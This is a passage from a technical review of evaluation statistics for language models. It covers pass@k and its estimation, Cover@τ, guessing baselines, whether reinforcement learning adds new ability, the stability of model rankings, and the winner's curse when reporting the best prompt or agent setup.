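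When every attempt at a task fails, the unbiased estimate is zero for every $k$, and so is its standard error if the evaluator puts $c/n$ into the variance formula. Yet twenty failures in a row are quite possible when $p$ is 5% or even 10%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson score interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that has a nonzero width even when there are no successes. For 0 successes in 20 attempts, it runs from 0% to 16%.

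### The same average, very different curves

Pass@k depends on how success probabilities are spread across tasks as well as on their average. Here are three imaginary models that all have a pass@1 of 50%:

| Success probabilities | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 on half the tasks, 0.1 on the rest | 50% | 59% | 70.5% | 82.6% | 29.5% |
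| 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Concavity explains the pattern. The average of a concave function is never higher than the function of the average, so for a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when every task has the same $p$. With two attempts the loss is exactly the variance of $p$ across tasks:

$$\text{pass@2} = 1-(1-\text{pass@1})^2-\text{Var}(p).$$

For the third model the variance is 0.25, which takes away the whole gain from a second attempt.

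Real tasks differ enough in difficulty for this to matter. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests to change existing software. A single attempt completed 39% to 67% of the chains on average, depending on the model. If all the chains had been equally hard for a given model, it would have completed at least 98% of them at least once in eight attempts, but the models completed only 60% to 84%. The hard chains were also largely the same for every model. On 44 chains, all ten models failed their first attempt, whereas independent failures would have produced about 0.2 such chains. On 19 chains, every model failed all eight attempts.

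The settings used to generate answers also change the spread, so one model can have several pass@k curves. For a small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied programs help when only one has to work. Fang and colleagues show a sharper trade-off in LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill in the words of an answer in any order. On 500 mathematics problems, filling in the words the model was most confident about first gave a pass@1 of 34.9% and a pass@16 of 46.5%, while a random order gave 25.1% and 63.0%.

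Training can change the spread too. Milletarì and Kundu found that reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's pass@1 by 4 to 15 points in five business settings but left its pass@20 almost unchanged.

### Solving tasks by guessing

Given enough attempts, any task with $p$ above zero will count as solved, even if the model solves it only by luck. If a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the model guesses at random each time, $p = 1/m$. With 30 possible answers, guessing reaches a pass@k of 64% at $k = 30$ and 97% at $k = 100$. With four-option multiple choice, it reaches 76% at $k = 5$. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason.

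Guessing that has little effect on a benchmark's pass@1 score can substantially inflate its pass@k score. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric that treats guessing as a minimal problem if it would pass less than 10% of the time. That threshold is sensible for pass@1, but a guesser with a 9% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 61% of the tasks within ten attempts. A pass@k score therefore needs a guessing baseline calculated for the same $k$.

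Models rarely guess blindly, and it can be hard to tell from a correct answer how the model reached it. Fang and colleagues describe an AIME problem about a tetrahedron in which the correct length is $20\sqrt{21}/63$. The contest asks only for the sum of the three whole numbers, $20 + 21 + 63 = 104$. A model sampled with their method invented coordinates that didn't fit the tetrahedron, got a length of 63/40, and added $63 + 1 + 40$ to get 104. Fang and colleagues think the model had memorised the answer and worked backwards. Pass@k counts this as a solution because the final answer is correct.

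### Cover@τ: how many tasks a model solves reliably

One remedy is to set a minimum success rate. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ, written $G(\tau)$, as the fraction of tasks that a model solves with probability at least $\tau$. The first of the three imaginary models above has a Cover@0.4 of 100% and a Cover@0.6 of 0%, while the third has 50% at both thresholds.

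Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The derivative of $1-(1-\tau)^k$ is $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, so for a single task

$$1-(1-p)^k=\int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau.$$

A task therefore collects the weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ at every threshold up to its own $p$. In the average over tasks, each threshold's weight counts only for the fraction of tasks that reach it, which is $G(\tau)$:

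$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ are the density of the Beta(1, $k$) distribution, which is the distribution of the lowest of $k$ numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each attempt can be modeled as one of these draws, counted as a success if the number is no higher than $p$. At least one attempt succeeds exactly when the lowest draw is no higher than $p$, so pass@k is the probability that a task's $p$ is at least as high as a random threshold set by the lowest of $k$ draws.

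As $k$ grows, the weight in pass@k shifts quickly toward low thresholds. With $k = 1$, every threshold has equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. With $k = 10$, 95% of the weight lies on thresholds below 0.26, and with $k = 100$, 95% lies below 0.03. Pass@100 is therefore almost the same whether a model solves a task 5% of the time or 95% of the time.

Dragoi and colleagues tested the measure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on versions they had trained further with reinforcement learning, using problems from the OMEGA mathematics benchmark. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, the original model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts, but its coverage dropped quickly once they required even modest reliability, such as $\tau = 0.2$. On a version of the set that differed from the training problems, the original model beat the trained ones at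 large $k$. It also did well at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage fell sharply by $\tau = 0.025$.

On five kinds of OMEGA problem that differed from the training problems, the original model's coverage averaged 14.9% at $\tau = 0.2$ and 1.1% at $\tau = 0.8$. The best of the trained models scored 33.6% and 23.3%.

The 100% score is no evidence of mathematical ability, because blind guessing among 30 answers would pass 99.9% of problems after 300 attempts. This doesn't prove that the original model was guessing, since Dragoi and colleagues checked only final answers and a model might reason its way to a correct one once in a hundred attempts. Cover@τ measures how reliably a model gets correct answers, whether by guessing or reasoning, so a threshold rules out blind guessing only if it is well above the guessing rate, which is 0.033 with 30 equally likely answers.

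Cover@τ also has practical drawbacks. Evaluators have to choose $\tau$, and the choice can change which model scores higher. On a set of integration problems, the training method GRPO scored 66.0% and another method, KL-Cov, scored 62.0% at $\tau = 0.2$, but at $\tau = 0.8$ GRPO scored 48.7% and KL-Cov 56.3%. Evaluators also have to estimate each task's $p$ from a limited number of attempts. A task with $p = 0.15$ should fail a threshold of 0.2, but about 46% of the time it will have two or more successes in ten attempts and appear to pass.

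### When one success is enough

A model that is right once in 200 attempts is of very little use to a student who asks for one answer and can't check it, but an intruder who can tell when a break-in has worked may need only one success. With $p = 0.005$, the intruder has a 63% chance of getting in within 200 attempts and a 92% chance within 500. If each attempt costs $10, the expected cost of the first success is $2,000. Cover@0.2 would score this task as zero despite the intruder's chance of getting in.

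D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k makes sense for generated programs because a failed program leaves the problem unchanged and the evaluator can pick out the working one afterwards. They reject pass@k for agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf because each attempt changes the state of the applications. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight four times before booking the right one has served the customer poorly.

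They also prove that on a benchmark that always starts from the same state and responds in the same way, pass@k equals the expected success rate of a program that replays stored actions without reading the screen. For each task, the program stores one successful sequence of actions if any of $k$ attempts produced one. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, such a program scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the advanced model whose actions it copied. On DigiWorld, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen of its simulated phone apps, the program scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

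D'Oro and colleagues present this as a flaw in fixed benchmarks. It is a flaw when judging a general-purpose assistant, but it may be an advantage for an attacker. An exploit that a model finds once in 200 attempts can work again on every machine with the same software and settings, so a rare success may become a reliable attack. If the targets differ as much as DigiWorld's apps do, the attacker has to start again on each one.

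Even when one success is enough, the model may not have contributed anything. A model can find a four-digit code by trying numbers at random, but a ten-line script could do the same. The model provides uplift only if it succeeds more often, or with fewer resources, than guessing or existing tools would with the same number of attempts.

$k$ should also reflect how many attempts the attacker can realistically make. Pass@k gives most of its weight to success-rate thresholds of around $1/k$ and below, so pass@8,192 counts tasks that the model solves once in several thousand attempts. Such rare successes could matter for a short program that a computer can check in a second. They matter much less for an attack on a network that takes hours and millions of tokens per attempt, especially if the defenders notice the failures.

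### When attempts aren't independent

The pass@k formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, so each attempt should start afresh. *ThunderSync* (2026), which tests software agents with three attempts per task, resets both the environment and the agent's history, and passes on no solutions or test results from earlier attempts. It allows a replacement attempt only after a fault in the testing equipment, and counts refusals and attempts that run out of budget as failures.

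Even after careful resetting, attempts may still be connected because they can share a hidden condition. Suppose a task's success probability is 0.5 when a service the agent relies on is working well and 0.1 when it is not, and each case is equally likely. The average is 0.3, so five attempts made at unrelated times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Five attempts made under the same condition would do so only 69% of the time. The hidden condition makes $p$ vary within a single task, which lowers pass@k, again because of concavity, and raises pass^k.

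*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked for links between results by measuring whether failures clustered in the order agents ran their missions. Across 19 combinations of agent and test condition, the correlation between one result and the next was at most 0.055. In the worst case, clustering made the confidence intervals about 7% too narrow. This suggests that the links were weak for those agents, although the check would miss the effect of a condition that stayed the same throughout the test.

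Counting things that aren't separate attempts causes a much larger error, as in the evaluation code that treated unit tests as attempts. Jiang and colleagues show that the resulting score also depends on the number of tests. A failed program that passed 2 of 5 tests got a pass@5 of 1.000, slightly higher than one that passed 4 of 10. On simulated results for three agents, the faulty method gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one gave 0 to 0.13.

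Dependence between attempts can also raise the chance of success. Someone guessing among 30 possible answers is certain to find the right one within 30 attempts if they remember which have failed, but has only a 64% chance if they forget. Attackers can likewise learn from their failures, by changing the prompt or telling the model what went wrong. Pass@k from independent attempts may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve in the same number of attempts.

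## Experiments that compare models at small and large numbers of attempts

The pass@k curves of two models can cross, so that one model does better with a single attempt and the other with a hundred. Researchers have used such crossings as evidence in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what the base model (the model before this training) could already do. In this common way of training models to reason, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely.

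*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models led at $k = 1$ but fell behind once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

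Yue and colleagues concluded that the training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce and adds no new ones. They found that the base model solved nearly every problem from the 2024 AIME contest that the trained model solved. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve.

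*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests why reinforcement learning might add so little. If every sampled attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reward, so training can't help with the problems where improvement is most needed. The paper's criterion for new ability is that a trained model solves problems its base model failed to solve in the same number of attempts.

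### What it takes to show a crossing

Researchers usually judge a crossing by eye or draw a separate error bar at each $k$. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, explains why neither is enough. Showing a crossing means showing both that the trained model is ahead at some small $k$ and that it is behind at a larger one. Checking 128 values of $k$ also creates more than a 5% chance that at least one 95% error bar misses the true value. But the standard correction for 128 comparisons is too strict, because results at neighboring values of $k$, such as pass@50 and pass@51, come from the same attempts and rise and fall almost together.

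Yang's method starts from the difference between the models on each task. Let $\psi_i(k)$ be the trained model's estimated pass@k on task $i$ minus the base model's. The average over $T$ tasks is the difference curve,

$$\hat D(k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\psi_i(k),$$

and its standard error is $\hat s(k)/\sqrt{T}$, where $\hat s(k)$ is the standard deviation of $\psi_i(k)$ across tasks.

A bootstrap then simulates how far chance could move the whole curve. Each round draws one random number $g_i$ per task from a standard normal distribution and calculates

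$$Z^*(k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i\left[\psi_i(k)-\hat D(k)\right].$$

Each task keeps the same $g_i$ at every $k$, so neighbouring points on the simulated curve move together as they do in the real data. The multiplier $c$ is the 95th percentile, across rounds, of the largest value of $|Z^*(k)|/\hat s(k)$ over all $k$. The band $\hat D(k) \pm c\,\hat s(k)/\sqrt{T}$ then contains the entire true curve in about 95% of experiments.

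Yang counts a crossing as supported only if the whole band is above zero at some $k$ and below zero at a larger $k$. A related test checks only whether the trained model falls behind at any $k$. In simulations based on one real pair of models, it detected the loss 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the standard correction.

### Retesting public models

Yang applied the rule to nine public models, using 1,000 mathematics problems and limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Four of the models were among the main evidence for sharpening in Yue and colleagues' paper. On the plotted curves, all four fell behind their base models at values of $k$ between 25 and 74. But only one of the nine, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, met the rule. Its band dropped below zero only from $k = 114$, by less than 0.1 points, and this result did not hold after a correction for testing several models.

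The other crossings may still be real, because the test often misses small losses. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long training, Yang estimates that a test of this size would detect the loss only 21% of the time. Half of Yang's problems came from MATH-500, which Yue and colleagues also used, but none came from Minerva, so the results don't directly test the 9% gap there.

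### How the token limit changes the result

Evaluators normally mark an answer wrong if the model runs out of tokens before finishing. Base models often write longer or less disciplined answers, so a tight limit can make them look worse than they are. Yang tested another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Unfinished answers, base / trained | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested | Crossing |
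|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% / 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% / 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | Visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% / 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Supported |

The trained model's lead shrank by more than half from the tightest token limit to the loosest. An evaluator who tested only at 8,000 tokens would have overstated the gain from training and missed the later loss.

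A token limit can also favour the base model. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL left 61% to 82% of their answers unfinished, compared with 50% for their base model, and did significantly worse than it at every $k$ up to 64. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, both had a higher pass@1 than the base model, and neither showed a statistically significant loss.

Token limits probably don't explain the crossings in the larger Qwen models that Yue and colleagues studied. Yang found that those models and their base models left at most 2% of answers unfinished, even with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

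### A cleaner test

Half of the 1,000 problems came from DeepScaleR's training data, so Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems from outside that data. Four trained models and their base models made 128 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Yang settled on the analysis before collecting the answers.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
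| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, first behind between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, first behind between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Crossings therefore happen with some models but not all. We can't yet attribute this difference to the larger models' size, because the four models were also trained differently.

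Unfinished answers can't have caused the trained models' two losses at large numbers of attempts, because the length limit mainly hurt the smaller base model. The base model left 7.8% of its answers unfinished, and the trained models left at most 0.7%. The data would still support DeepScaleR's crossing even if 83% of the base model's failed unfinished answers had been correct. Above that share, DeepScaleR's lead at small numbers of attempts would be too small for the data to support.

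At $k = 128$, the difference between two models can be counted in solved problems. DeepScaleR failed on 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and solved 12 that the base model had not. This net loss of 21 problems out of 1,060 accounts for the 2.0-point difference in the table. ProRL lost 33 problems and gained 11.

The 12 and 11 newly solved problems would count as new ability by the curriculum-learning paper's standard, but they are weak evidence because a base model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still fails 128 times in a row about 53% of the time. No finite number of attempts can distinguish a problem that a model can't solve from one that it solves very rarely. Yue and colleagues similarly acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

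Anyone who takes a single answer from DeepScaleR gets the 7.6-point gain. The loss at large numbers of attempts matters only to someone who can check up to 128 answers. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

Yang found that training can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that was equally difficult for the base model, so training does more than make easy problems easier and hard ones harder. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Its average success rate on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, while its pass@128 fell from 100% to 50%.

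Yang calls a problem locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. In the model pairs whose pass@k curves crossed, 2% to 3% of problems were locked. Without them, the trained model no longer falls behind at large numbers of attempts, but this follows almost by definition, because they are all the problems that only the base model solved.

The models' answers are better evidence that something unusual happened. More than 99% of the answers to locked problems finished normally. On these problems, a single wrong answer typically made up 51% to 58% of a model's attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained model still sometimes solved. On about half of the locked problems, that answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

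In one locked problem, the task is to find the volume left after removing a region around each corner of a cube. The regions overlap along the edges, and the correct answer is 179/250. DeepScaleR answered 89/125, the result of ignoring the overlap, in 125 of 128 attempts. In some of those attempts, it mentioned the overlap in its reasoning and then dismissed it.

Yang also gave ProRL the beginnings of correct solutions to nine locked problems and let it continue. Given the first 4,096 tokens, it reached the right answer in 17% of attempts, and 32 of its 44 successes came from one problem.

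Some problems may appear locked only because of bad luck. If a model has a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt and training doesn't change that chance, the trained model will still fail 128 times in a row about 37% of the time. Yang checked this by running more attempts on 22 problems that ProRL had failed at the 16,000-token limit, for a total of 4,352 attempts at each. ProRL never solved 13 of them, so bad luck probably explains only a minority of the 22 failures.

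### Measuring up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their base models, training data and methods, so Yang trained five versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Yang tested all five on 3,000 new problems with 256 attempts per problem, then ran 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

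The four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at values of $k$ between 178 and 234 and were still behind at 4,096. By then they trailed by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000 (about 0.3 to 0.6 points), whereas one of them had led by about 23 points at $k = 1$. Only that version met the rule for a supported crossing, and even its band included zero at $k = 4{,}096$. The evidence that GRPO causes a loss at some large $k$ is therefore stronger than the evidence that the loss lasts.

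The supervised version stayed ahead throughout and led by 24 problems at $k = 4{,}096$, with the whole band for that lead above zero. This fits Yue and colleagues' result for distillation, which also trains a model on worked solutions. The base model gave about 18 different answers per problem, the supervised version about 9 and the GRPO versions about 4.

Yang also tried to predict the results at 4,096 attempts from the first 256. The best guesses put one GRPO version ahead of the base model and the supervised version behind it, but the reverse happened in both cases. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance will both usually fail all 256 attempts, but within 4,096 attempts the first succeeds about 98% of the time and the second about 4%.

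### Why more tasks help more than more attempts

Yang splits the variance of the difference curve into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}\{\hat D(k)\}=\frac{1}{T}\Big\{\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_i(k))}_{\text{differences between tasks}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\psi_i(k)\mid p_i,q_i)\right]}_{\text{luck in the attempts}}\Big\}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the base and trained models' success probabilities on task $i$, and $\Delta_i(k)$ is the true difference in pass@k. More attempts per task reduce only the second part, while more tasks reduce both. The first part is large because training helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

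In simulations based on DeepScaleR at the 16,000-token limit, Yang compared two ways to divide about a million attempts among tasks. A strict test detected the late loss 88% of the time with 4,000 tasks and 128 attempts per model on each, and 49% of the time with 1,000 tasks and 512 attempts per model on each.

Extra tasks help only if each task has enough attempts to reach the values of $k$ where the loss occurs. In simulations of one GRPO version, which falls behind well after $k = 64$, a test with 64 attempts per task never detected the loss, even with 32,000 tasks. Yang recommends matching the number of attempts per task to the largest $k$ of interest and using the rest of the budget for more tasks.

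### Is pass@k a stable way to rank models?

Two papers seem to disagree about how stable pass@k comparisons are. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) finds that pass@k gives unstable rankings and recommends replacing it. *MaP* (Wang, Tian et al., 2025) uses pass@k to make comparisons during pretraining more stable.

Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. For questions marked right or wrong, they start by treating every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate for a question is

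$$\frac{c+1}{n+2},$$

and the model's score is the average over questions. Twenty failures in a row give 4.5% instead of zero. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability, and Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The interval covers only luck in the attempts at those particular questions.

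Hariri and colleagues prove that when models have the same number of attempts, the Bayesian estimate ranks them in the same order as average accuracy, so their experiments in effect compare pass@k with pass@1. The Bayesian estimate's advantage over the average is its uncertainty interval.

One study tested eleven models on four mathematics contests and measured how many attempts per question each scoring method needed before its ranking of the models converged to a reference ranking. The Bayesian estimate needed about 44 attempts on average on one contest, compared with about 70 for pass@k, and the figures on another were 27 and 49. On the other two contests, pass@k often failed to converge within the 80 attempts available.

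The reference ranking used average accuracy over all 80 attempts, which favours the average. If two models' curves cross, pass@8 can correctly rank them in the opposite order from pass@1, but this test would count that as an error. Noise is also part of the problem, since pass@k was slower to reach the final ranking in a simulation where all the methods eventually agreed.

Wang and colleagues had a different standard of success. They scored a model at successive points in its pretraining and measured how consistently the score rose, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every later score is higher and near 0 if the scores move at random. They compared pass@16 with the average of the same 16 answers and with a single answer generated at temperature zero:

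| Benchmark | Single answer | Average of 16 answers | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Averaging 16 answers accounts for more than half of the improvement over a single answer on the two programming benchmarks and about a quarter on MATH, but none on GSM8K. Pass@16 did best on all four benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, guessing inflates pass@k and the metric made the scores less consistent, so Wang and colleagues advise against using it for them.

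Their mathematical argument for pass@k is weaker than these results. They show that a pass@k estimate from $n$ answers can vary much less than a single right-or-wrong result, but the average of those answers does too. On one task, the variance of pass@k is roughly $k^2(1-p)^{2(k-1)}$ times that of the average. For $k = 4$, this factor is about 8.5 when $p = 0.1$ and 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, so pass@4 is noisier than the average on the hard task and steadier on the easier one.

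Lower variance doesn't by itself make two similar models easier to tell apart, because pass@k also changes the gap between them. On a single task where each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the gap and the standard error both change by a factor of about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, so their ratio stays about the same. Pass@k can therefore improve a comparison mainly by giving more weight to harder tasks, which may suit a model early in training that rarely solves anything on its first attempt.

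Wang and colleagues also asked whether scores before fine-tuning predict how models rank afterwards. They trained 12 small models in different ways and then fine-tuned them all identically. With single answers, half of the 66 pairs swapped order, as many as expected by chance, while with pass@16, 15 pairs swapped. The number of swaps fell steadily as $k$ rose from 1 to 16, so averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement. One possible reason is that fine-tuning makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, as Yue and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning. But the 66 pairs come from only 12 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

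## Experiments and audits on reporting the best prompt, agent setup or model

Evaluators who pick the best of several prompts, agent setups or models need to know how far the winner's score will drop on new tasks. Formulas for the winner's curse can predict the drop only if the evaluator knows how noisy the scores are and how strongly they are correlated. Researchers have therefore measured the drop, mostly by choosing a winner on some tasks and scoring it again on others. It was less than a point on some benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, and more than 20 points in some searches that reused the same 16 tasks.

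### Choosing among a hundred prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures the fall for classification prompts. The experiment recorded which items each prompt got right, so the selection could be repeated many times without rerunning the models. It used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2), telling subjective sentences from objective ones (Subj) and sorting news stories by topic (AG News). Each repeat scored up to 100 prompts on 20 to 200 items and picked the best.

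The upward bias in the winning prompt's score grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items. The bias reached 8.8 points on Subj with 100 prompts and 100 items. The replays also predicted the bias of a live search with EvoPromptGA, which breeds new prompts from old ones, to within a 90% margin on all three tasks.

Yet by two different estimates, the full pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts. These findings seem to conflict. With 100 items, a score has a standard error of at most 5 points, so using the exact $\kappa_J$, 3.5 independent prompts would inflate the top score by at most about 4.7 points.

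The explanation is that an effective number can measure different things. One of the two estimates is a participation ratio, which comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a matrix describing how the prompts' results vary together:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For a correlation matrix, the ratio is $J$ when the prompts' results are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. Suppose 100 equally good prompts have a correlation of 0.55 between each pair. One eigenvalue is then 55.45 and the other 99 are 0.45 each, so the ratio is 3.2. The large eigenvalue reflects the error that all the prompts share, which doesn't affect which one scores highest. Each prompt also has its own independent error, so picking the top scorer still selects among 100 independent errors. The expected excess is $\kappa_{100}\sqrt{0.45}$, or 1.68 standard errors, which is 8.4 points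 if the standard error is 5. About 13 independent prompts would give the same excess.

The second estimate is calculated from the observed gap between the winner's score and its true accuracy, so it depends on the formula used. A gap of 1.58 standard errors corresponds to 3.5 candidates under the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln J}$ but to 11 under the exact $\kappa_J$. An effective number of candidates is therefore safe to use only with the formula that produced it.

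The preprint compares six ways to report the winner: no correction, a simple split of the items, cross-fitting, a bootstrap, and two corrections from extreme value theory, one using the full number of prompts and the other using the effective number. No other method had a lower mean squared error than the correction using the effective number. The correction using the full number subtracted so much that it did worse than no correction. For $J = 105$ prompts, $\sqrt{2\ln J}$ is 3.05 standard errors, and subtracting that much increases the average error whenever the true excess is less than half of it.

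The effective number of prompts was 2% to 4% of the actual number for prompts written by a language model, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. This suggests that model-written prompts add especially little variety, but the percentage also depends on the size of the group, so the comparison is fair only between groups of similar size. With a correlation of 0.6, the participation ratio is 24% of the number of prompts in a group of ten and 3% in a group of eighty.

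The preprint also examines how to divide a fixed budget between trying more prompts and testing each on more items. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, it was best to spend nearly all of the budget on items, but on a task with room for improvement, trying more prompts continued to help. These results come from small models giving short answers. Agent setups that differ in their tools and software may be less alike than a hundred wordings of one instruction, which would make their scores less correlated.

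### A baseline for the luckiest guesser

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, had applied similar reasoning to guessing. Researchers often say that a model has learned something if its best prompt beats random guessing. Yauney and Mimno argue that the best of $J$ prompts should have to beat the best of $J$ random guessers. If $F(t)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $t$ of $T$ questions right, the expected score of the best guesser is

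$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[1-F(t)^J\right].$$

On 50 questions with four options each, one random guesser averages 25%, but the best of 20 averages about 37%. Yauney and Mimno tried different worked examples in the prompts of six language models on 16 tasks to find the best ones. More than 20% of the results that beat the average score of one random guesser failed to beat the expected best score of several.

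A reader can apply the stronger baseline to any published score that comes with the number of prompts and questions, without held-out tasks or individual results. The baseline treats the guessers as independent, which makes it too strict when the prompts give similar answers. It also tests only for some ability above guessing, so a model that clearly beats the luckiest guesser may still have a badly inflated score.

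### The score of a search and the score of its winner

Many searches write new prompts in response to the scores of earlier ones, so the list of candidates itself depends on the tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish two numbers that such a search could report. One is the score of the winning prompt on the tasks used in the search. The other is the performance to expect on new tasks if someone runs the same search again and uses whatever prompt it returns:

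$$\theta(B)=\operatorname{E}\left[\mu\big(W,\hat a(B;D)\big)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of tasks used in the search, $\hat a(B;D)$ is the prompt that a search with budget $B$ returns, and $\mu$ is that prompt's expected score on a new task $W$. The average is over new tasks, different sets of search tasks and the randomness of the search. It suits a developer deciding whether to adopt the search method. The winning prompt's true score may be higher or lower than this average.

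Zhang and colleagues propose a reporting method called SIREN. It starts with the shortlist of prompts that a finished search kept and a set of tasks the search never used.

1. Split the tasks at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
3. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average.
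4. Repeat with new splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the tasks, allowing for each task's effect on both the weights and the final scores.

When two prompts are almost tied, the winner can change from split to split, and the usual calculation of uncertainty doesn't account for those changes. Using weights instead of choosing a single winner in each split avoids this problem. In simulations with two prompts, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time in the worst case when the method chose a single winner, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time when it used weights.

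The main experiment tested 176 combinations of two MMLU-Pro subjects (mathematics and law), 11 open models, four search budgets and two search methods, one of them from DSPy, a toolkit that optimises prompts automatically. The winner's score exceeded a reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each score would lead a developer to choose correctly between the tuned prompts and the default one. The choice based on the winner's score matched the reference's in 109 of the 176 cases, and the choice based on SIREN matched it in 167.

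This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value assumes that the user follows SIREN's weighting rule. At the setting used in the main experiment, a prompt's weight is proportional to $e^{\text{accuracy}}$, which barely distinguishes good prompts from bad ones. Two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, for a weighted average accuracy of about 35%. A user who chose the better prompt would get 40%. Some of the winner's apparent bias is therefore the best prompt's real advantage over an average one.

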